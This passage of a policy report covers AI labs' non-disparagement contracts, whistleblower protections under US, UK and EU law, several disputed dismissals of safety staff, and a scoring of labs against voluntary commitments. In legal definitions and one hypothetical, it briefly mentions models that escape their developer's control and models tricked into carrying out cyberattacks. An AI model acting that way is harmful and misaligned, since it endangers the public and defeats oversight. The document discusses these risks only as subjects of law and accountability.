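A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in July 2024 that the company had routinely used non-disparagement terms (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). They appeared by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

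McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. He conceded that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June. He said former staff could now disclose that they had signed, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised a safety concern. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed this as the company's position.

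Somebody who turned down two months' severance at a salary of $300,000 would lose $50,000 that she had not yet earned. Kokotajlo risked 40 times as much in equity that he already owned. Non-disparagement clauses are also common in severance agreements, partly because a dismissed employee may give a one-sided account that the company can't answer without revealing private details about other staff.

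Anthropic was less candid about secrecy. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, and a former employee confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. McCandlish then replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. He may not have known the wording of every contract, but a secret ban on criticism misleads outsiders in the same way at any lab.

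The exception for safety also left former employees unsure whether they could criticise, for instance, how Anthropic lobbies against a law, since the company might not count this as safety. Neel Nanda, who had signed one of the concealed agreements, asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the terms on other subjects. He later reported that it had released him from his whole agreement. Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

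Anthropic began removing the terms about two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, but acknowledged them publicly only after Habryka's post. An announcement in May would have reflected better on the company. Nanda, who had more reason than most to resent the clause, did not think Anthropic had acted very badly.

### The lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that some British employees of Google DeepMind were protesting a contract term that banned them from criticising Google for life. Many had accepted the clause as a condition of being hired, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). At OpenAI, by contrast, people often discovered the terms only as they left. Someone who sees the clause before she is hired can at least compare offers, though she may not look closely at a term that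 will matter only after she leaves.

Colleagues started checking their contracts after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military work. She told the BBC that she was in principle forbidden for life from criticising Google but had decided to speak anyway, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*.

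Google told staff that it does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. New recruits no longer have to accept a ban that continues after they leave, but existing contracts have not changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

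If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would give up little by deleting it from the old contracts. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The reason may be more ordinary, such as the trouble of amending thousands of contracts or a legal department that dislikes giving up rights. Google could avoid amending each contract by sending a short letter that releases everyone from the clause. Until it does, employees have to rely on an assurance that later managers could withdraw.

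They also know that technology companies sometimes enforce such clauses. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her critical memoir because she had signed a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. Meta called the book false and defamatory. The arbitrator considered the contract and did not decide whether the book was accurate.

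### Terms that the law will not enforce

A contract can't override every right to speak. These are the most relevant limits in the United States and Britain.

| Law | What a contract cannot prevent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US National Labor Relations Act | Employees discussing pay and working conditions together | Excludes supervisors and managers |
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | Telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible breach of securities law | Does not cover talking to the press |
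| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Giving a trade secret in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected breach of law | Does not cover dangers that break no law |
| California Government Code, section 12964.5 | Discussing unlawful acts in the workplace | Does not cover conduct that is reckless but legal |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J | Making a protected disclosure | Does not cover criticism in general |

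American labour law protects workers' right to discuss their working conditions, and in 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, applied this protection to severance agreements. McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had offered 11 workers severance pay on condition that they did not criticise it or disclose the agreement's terms. The board ruled that even offering such broad terms was unlawful. A lab engineer who complains about 80-hour weeks before a launch might benefit from this ruling, but a research director who supervises a team probably would not. It is also doubtful whether a warning that a model could help terrorists is about working conditions. The board often reverses its own rulings when its membership changes, so staff cannot count on this one lasting.

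Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule can cover reports of a safety problem if a lab has misled its investors about it, for example by telling them that it completes tests it skips. The SEC can penalize a company for a contract's wording without finding an employee whom the contract silenced. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting.

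In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements. Their letter alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up government whistleblower rewards. Whistleblower Network News reports that the whistleblowers' lawyers also invoked the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law against corporate fraud.

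The complaint was only an allegation. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to share information with federal authorities. That number would be useful because staff should never need permission to report a suspected securities violation to the SEC.

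California law applies to much of the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under section 12964.5, an exit agreement that restricts what departing employees say about their workplace must state that they may still discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell them that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that minimum, but a week is very little time to find a lawyer who understands equity in a private company. California also forbids employers from making workers sign a release to get wages they are owed. It is uncertain whether OpenAI's unusual equity units would count as wages.

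OpenAI's agreement may also have been unenforceable under ordinary contract law, which normally requires each side to give the other something of value, called consideration. The agreement offered people the right to keep equity they had already earned, and a promise to hand over what one already owes usually doesn't count as consideration. OpenAI could have answered that its founding documents had made the equity conditional from the start. The signer who went to METR later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

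In Britain, section 43J voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects from retaliation. The rest of the term may survive. A DeepMind engineer who reasonably believes that a system is likely to endanger people's safety can therefore report this to a suitable authority in the public interest, even if her contract bans criticism of the company. The law sets stricter conditions for going to a newspaper. If she writes that Google should not sell AI to armies, she is expressing a moral and political opinion, and section 43J may not help her.

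All these protections give a former employee a good defence if the company sues, but she may still have to pay for a lawyer and wait a year or more for a decision. She also has to recognise in advance that the clause is void. In the earlier calculation, the law may reduce the chance of losing $2 million from 5% to 1%, but an expected loss of $20,000 would still deter many people.

### What a lab may reasonably keep secret

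Labs have good reasons to impose confidentiality, some of which concern safety. A departing researcher may know how to reproduce a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. She may also know which prompts defeat a model's safeguards, or the details of an unpatched software flaw that the model found. Publishing these could help criminals as well as competitors. People who want AI development to slow down have a further reason to support such secrecy, since a leaked method could speed up every other lab.

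These arguments justify protecting specified information for as long as its release would do damage, but not forbidding someone to say that the managers are reckless. A lab could meet its legitimate needs with a contract that lists the kinds of information it covers, allows reports to authorities, and contains no ban on criticism. If the lab wants a dismissed employee to keep quiet about the dismissal, it can offer her extra money for a promise limited to that subject, and let her tell people that she made the promise.

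Even so, removing non-disparagement clauses leaves much of the problem in place. The METR signer thought confidentiality agreements did more than non-disparagement terms to hold back criticism of labs, because the most telling criticism usually depends on something a person saw inside. A former employee can say "I don't trust their tests" without revealing a secret, but readers will want to know which test failed. The signer also mentioned informal pressure. Whatever their contracts say, people may worry that a lab could collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for her friends who still work there.

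### What silence can tell outsiders

Nobody can count the warnings that people withhold, but an example can show how much a ban on criticism reduces what outsiders learn from silence. Suppose 100 people have left a lab and 50 of them have serious concerns. Without a ban, 20 of the worried people speak publicly, so 30 of the 80 silent people are worried. The chance that a silent person is worried has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, which makes silence mildly reassuring. With a ban, only two speak, so 48 of the 98 silent people are worried, or 49%, and their silence is almost no evidence that the lab is safe.

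These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. OpenAI did not face criticism from hundreds of people after it released its former staff from non-disparagement terms, though a few current and former employees soon signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Most leavers may have had no serious complaint, or confidentiality terms, financial ties or reluctance to be in the news may still have held them back. Hilton thought that most people were not inclined to disparage a former employer anyway, and he admitted that outsiders have little insight into how constrained the signers felt.

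The LessWrong post proposed a partial remedy, based on the "warrant canaries" that some internet companies publish. A company states that it has never received a secret demand for customer data, and removes the statement if it receives one. Former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI could likewise say so publicly. If Bob and Joe do this and Alice does not, her silence becomes slightly stronger evidence that she is under a ban. It would not prove it, because she may be busy, private or uninterested.

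The uncertainty matters most when former employees later judge the company from outside. The post's list of former OpenAI staff included people at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Hilton objected that criticising companies is not normally part of such a job, and Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone on the list who had ever signed. Both may be right, but a secret agreement would have prevented an evaluator from disclosing the conflict of interest to her new employer. Governments and outside assessors can ask every candidate, before hiring her, whether she is free to criticise the labs she will examine.

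## Where an employee can report a danger, and what the law protects

An employee who is free to speak still has to decide whom to tell. Her manager could stop a dangerous launch immediately, but may be the person pushing for it. A newspaper could warn the public, but a lab in California could usually dismiss her for talking to one without breaking any whistleblower law.

### Four requests from lab employees

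On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the first news of OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two worked or had worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold a lab to account while governments have little oversight of it. They wrote that their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were unregulated.

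The signatories first asked labs to stop forbidding criticism about risks and using vested equity to punish it. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this. In its May 2025 safety framework, Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. Google no longer puts a lifetime ban on criticism in new recruits' contracts, but has left it in older ones.

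Their second request was for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI responded by mentioning its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline meets at most part of the request, because callers have to trust the company's assurance that they can't be traced, and their reports stay inside the company.

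Third, the signatories wanted labs to let staff voice concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Labs have moved some way towards this. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes "largely freewheeling policies" that allow top researchers to argue about AI on social media. But this freedom depends on the company's tolerance, and three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 made some people doubt how far it extends.

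The last request was that labs not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their contracts in 2024 but did not add this protection. A lab has better reasons to refuse this request than the other requests, since the employee would decide whether the other processes had failed, and the information might help a competitor or a criminal. The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists.

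### When a danger breaks no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law to a public agency, or to someone in the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. The law therefore protects an engineer who reports false accounts, but it may not protect one who reports that a new model could help terrorists, because releasing the model may be legal.

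*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a lab whose own tests show that users can trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee tells a government agency in confidence. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the lab had broken any law, and so doubtful whether the employee could do anything if the lab fired her.

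Federal law has the same gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has usually protected the staff of one industry at a time, often after a disaster. For example, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people at listed companies who report suspected fraud. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public, but it helps them only if they can connect a danger to something the company told investors.

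Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger without identifying a broken law, but most private-sector employees cannot. Sayidali and colleagues mention New York State as an exception.

Britain's Employment Rights Act protects reports of a likely danger to somebody's health or safety even if the employer has broken no law, so a DeepMind engineer in London is better protected in this respect than a colleague in California.

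The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has expressly included breaches of the EU's AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. The directive may therefore protect more reports of danger than the American approach does.

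### What SB 53 protects

In September 2025, California tried to close part of the gap with SB 53, a law for companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law's whistleblower section applies to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. A member of a team that tests models for biological weapons risks clearly qualifies, but a product designer who sees the team's results probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor who isn't an employee.

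A covered employee may report her company's activities if she has reasonable cause to believe they create a catastrophic risk that puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". A risk counts as catastrophic only if the company's model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. An attack that injured 40 people and did $800 million of damage would meet neither threshold.

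A covered employee may also report a violation of the rest of SB 53, even if the danger falls below these thresholds. Sayidali and colleagues leave out this second ground when they criticise the thresholds and write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above them. The rest of the law requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab promises to test every model for cyberattacks and skips the test, an employee can report the broken promise without having to show that anyone is likely to die.

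SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would have a stronger case today if the danger was large enough. Employees not covered by SB 53 can also report violations under the older section 1102.5, so being covered matters most when a danger involves no violation of the law.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside safety groups.

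Companies above the revenue threshold must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but this provision does not expressly prohibit the company from doing so.

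A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the more demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation and usually control the documents that could prove it. Despite its title, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the law a step forward, partly because it protects internal reports and requires labs to tell employees about their rights.

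### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover more people and more dangers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Chuck Grassley, introduced the bill in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of casualties, and it also covers security flaws that could let someone steal an advanced AI system.

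A whistleblower could go to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back with double her lost pay. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue the company if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

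The bill has not become law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no action since the bill went to that committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The amendment was probably still waiting for a vote in the full Senate in mid-October, because *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was then still comparing the version that the full House had passed with one from a Senate committee.

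### From the manager to the newspaper

The table shows what each body of law protects as a report moves further from the employee's desk.

| Recipient | California | US federal law | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Breaches of law; for covered employees, also catastrophic dangers | Fraud at listed companies and other specific wrongs | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Breaches of law and dangers to health or safety |
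| Internal hotline | As for a manager; large labs must run an anonymous one | As for a manager; listed companies must take anonymous complaints about accounting | As for a manager; companies with 50 or more workers must run a channel | As for a manager; no general duty to run one |
| Board | Probably as for a manager | Probably as for a manager | As for a manager | As for a manager |
| Government | Any agency for breaches; attorney general or a federal authority for catastrophic dangers | The agency responsible for the particular wrong | Designated authorities, without going to the employer first | Official list of regulators, if the worker reasonably thinks the claim substantially true |
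| Outside safety group | None | None | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions, unless the employer has authorised it |
| Press | None | None | Only under strict conditions | Only under strict conditions |

Reporting a danger to a manager is the quickest remedy and usually exposes no secrets, but it identifies the employee to somebody who can affect her pay. A hotline avoids this if it is truly anonymous. In a team of six, however, a detailed description of a failed test may be enough to identify her, and if she leaves out the details, the report may be too vague to investigate.

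SB 53 does not name the board as a recipient of employees' reports, though a director would often count as someone with authority over the employee. The quarterly reports are probably more important, because they reach directors even if no employee dares to approach one. At OpenAI, where Sam Altman is both chief executive and a director, the company could lawfully withhold a report from him if the report accused him.

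Governments can demand documents and keep a source confidential. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Beginning in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports without names. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. Britain's official list of regulators to which workers can report was not written with advanced AI in mind, so an engineer worried about a model that evades control would have to work out whether, say, the workplace safety regulator was the right body.

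American law mostly does not protect employees who take their concerns beyond government. Bullock and Arnold note that even the federal bill would probably not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They think some limit is sensible, because a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor.

The EU and Britain allow employees to go public as a last resort. Under the EU directive, an employee can do so if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. In Britain, going to the press normally has to be reasonable in the circumstances and not for personal gain. The worker must also meet a condition such as having already told her employer or reasonably expecting retaliation if she did.

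British law also treats a report to an outside person as a report to the employer if the employer has authorised a procedure for such reports. A British lab could therefore name an outside evaluator as a recipient and give its staff full protection when they report to it.

### Two dismissals with disputed reasons

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. By his account, he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its work, and had shared it with some of the directors, and OpenAI had given him a formal warning. He said he was later dismissed for leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a safety-planning document, after removing what he considered sensitive. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, notes that he had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign,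 but stresses that this is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and disputed his description of its security. Both accounts could be partly true, since managers who disliked the memo may also have believed that sharing the document broke the rules. Current California law might protect the memo to the directors if the theft of a model created a catastrophic risk, but it would not protect the message to the outside researchers. If he sued, the case would probably depend on whether OpenAI could prove that it would have dismissed him for the message alone.

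In the second case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern and argue that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation.

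The timing is suspicious, but a company cannot ignore a genuine complaint of discrimination because the accused person recently criticised a product. It may also owe the complainant confidentiality, so it cannot easily publish its evidence. SB 53 would probably not help the executive, because its catastrophic risks do not include harm to children who see unsuitable material. She would need to show that she had reported a suspected breach of some other law. In Britain, reporting a likely danger to children's health could be enough.

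### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

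OpenAI has not published details. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate reason to be careful with it, since such details could help an attacker.

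The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who was working on a commitment between several labs to keep AI reasoning readable, said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that the IT department had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

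In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to a news site and said they had not gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They also warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI.

Their legal position depends on which conversation led to which dismissal.

- **Manager, hotline or board:** If one of them had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 internally, and this contributed to the dismissal, the law would apply. Balesni said he had worked with executives and the board on the commitment about AI reasoning, but discussing a policy is not necessarily reporting a danger.
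- **Government:** None of the published accounts describes a report to an official, which would have had the clearest protection.
- **Outside safety group:** This is where Korbak and Balesni locate the dispute, and California law does not protect it. OpenAI had invited METR in, so the disagreement is about how much they were authorised to share.
- **Press:** They deny the leak. If they had made it, they would have had no protection under SB 53.

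Wang's case does not fit this list, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her was about access to information, not whom she told.

Before the three published their letter, Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the article on whistleblower laws, said he knew of no law that protected disclosure to outside safety organisations, and that "it probably shouldn't be" protected. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would reserve judgment until he knew more. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers".

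Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch answer the broader argument for leaving these decisions to companies, though they do not address Bullock by name. In September, Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The writers argue that if a company can decide afterwards that its staff told an evaluator too much, it will share only what it wants to share. They help whistleblowers for a living and are not neutral, but this danger exists even if OpenAI was right about all three employees.

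Bullock has the better argument against a general right to give company secrets to any group that calls itself a safety organisation. His argument is weaker when the lab has chosen the evaluator and the evaluator has promised confidentiality. A narrow rule could protect staff who answer such an evaluator's questions in good faith and within a written scope. The lab could still dismiss someone who sent the same material elsewhere. Employees would also know the limits before they spoke, which Korbak did not, if his account is accurate.

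### Petitions and union talks

Employees can also act together. In July 2026, staff at several labs launched a petition called "pacing the frontier", which more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have backed, according to Curi. A lab can dismiss one critic and find a replacement within months, but dismissing hundreds of researchers would force it to give up much of its work. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars. Signing a petition also reveals no secrets, so the company has no reason to accuse a signatory of mishandling information.

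Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation, and OpenAI has recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company says its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were responding to a political backlash, so pressure from researchers was not the only cause.

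Google DeepMind employees in London have tried to make their influence more permanent by seeking union recognition. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed the bid, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Only union members voted, but recognition would give union representation to about 1,000 people. The workers wanted Google to end US and Israeli military use of its AI, restore an old promise not to build weapons, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

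Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public mediation service, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports. The unions welcomed the offer. Google described the request as bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday". Recognition on those terms would give staff an organisation with its own officials and lawyers, which could keep pressing the company after the employees who wrote a petition had left, but it would not give them a vote on military contracts or model releases. A right to refuse work would matter more for safety, because an engineer could decline to help with a release she thought reckless without proving that anyone had broken the law.

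Employee protests can fail even when many people join them. In 2018, Google abandoned Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. In 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks despite more than 600 signatures opposing the deal. Former and current employees told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018. Employees also do not always use collective pressure to increase oversight. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

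A petition is also a poor way to report a specific flaw. If only five people know that a model failed a particular test, they would have to tell 1,000 people about the failure to collect 1,000 signatures.

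## Scoring a lab against its voluntary commitments

Employees can often see whether their company keeps a promise, but outsiders have to judge from what the company publishes. Labs have also worded many of their promises so loosely that people could argue endlessly about whether a lab has kept them. Anyone checking such a promise first has to turn it into yes-or-no questions.

Labs have made three important sets of voluntary commitments to governments. At the White House in July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises about testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on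 Super Intelligence. SpaceX's AI division, under the name xAI, signed the 2024 and 2026 commitments but not the 2023 ones.

### From a promise to a yes-or-no question

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. For example, they drew four indicators from a sentence that committed companies to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children".

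A scorer has to decide which models the commitments cover. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company with a weaker model could have said that the commitments didn't apply to it. The September version compared models with each company's own best model instead. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring every company on its flagship model.

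They accepted as evidence only information that a company had itself released by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This rule treats companies evenly, since each one controls what it publishes, but it protects a company from evidence that it broke a promise. The Washington Post's report about GPT-4o's hurried safety tests, for instance, could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

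Last, the scorer must decide how much evidence to require. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, earned the point.

Two of the researchers independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, for 480 scores in all. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the other 117. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the indicators evidently left a lot to judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the promises.

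The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, so it had much less time than the others to publish anything.

### Scoring the protection of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, so in 2023 the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. This commitment, scored on three indicators, had the lowest average score.

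| What the company promised | What Anthropic had published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the weights in a secure environment | A description of security measures for the weights, including controls that need two people | 1 |
| To run a programme that detects threats from insiders | A safety framework indicating that such a programme existed | 1 |
| To give access only to staff whose jobs require it | A description of tools for managing access, with no specific statement about the weights | 0 |

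Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. Amazon had published enough for one point, and Adobe for none.

Anthropic very likely limits who can reach its model weights, since it uses two-person controls and has an insider-threat programme, so its zero probably doesn't reflect a security failure. One explicit sentence about these limits in its framework could have earned the point and brought its total level with OpenAI's.

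Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this commitment. The abstract reports 17%, and the introduction lists the software company Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The detailed table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the companies' total from 8 to 11 of 48 possible points and the average to 23%. The average is low either way, but the discrepancy is a reason to check individual scores before relying on a total.

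### What a zero means, and what a high score means

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments in 2023 was a promise to report publicly. If six of ten companies run an insider-threat programme but only two describe it in public, eight companies score zero, although four of them have kept their promise.

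Secrecy can be reasonable here, because a detailed account of a lab's security would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more. Their argument is convincing for disclosing whether a programme exists, but weaker for disclosing how it works.

A high score shows that a company has disclosed a lot, not that it is safe. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some child sexual exploitation from being detected. Anthropic earned four points for labelling AI-made images and sound, although it made no models that produce either. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%.

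The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, because a company can score well by continuing to do what it did before it signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group may have worked harder, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for those companies' business.

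A lab's total score also combines promises of very different importance. The 30 indicators include support for climate research and for educating workers, which may be worthwhile but is weak evidence of whether a lab can contain a dangerous model. The labs rank in a different order when scored only on the 19 indicators that concern red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), information sharing, security, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and public reporting.

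| Lab | All 30 indicators | The 19 on testing, security and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (83%) | 16 (84%) |
| Anthropic | 24 (80%) | 18 (95%) |
| Google | 23 (77%) | 13 (68%) |
| Meta | 20 (67%) | 11 (58%) |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one point in the full ranking, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the lead does not show that OpenAI keeps its promises better. Scoring disagreements are less likely to explain the gap between these two companies and Meta.

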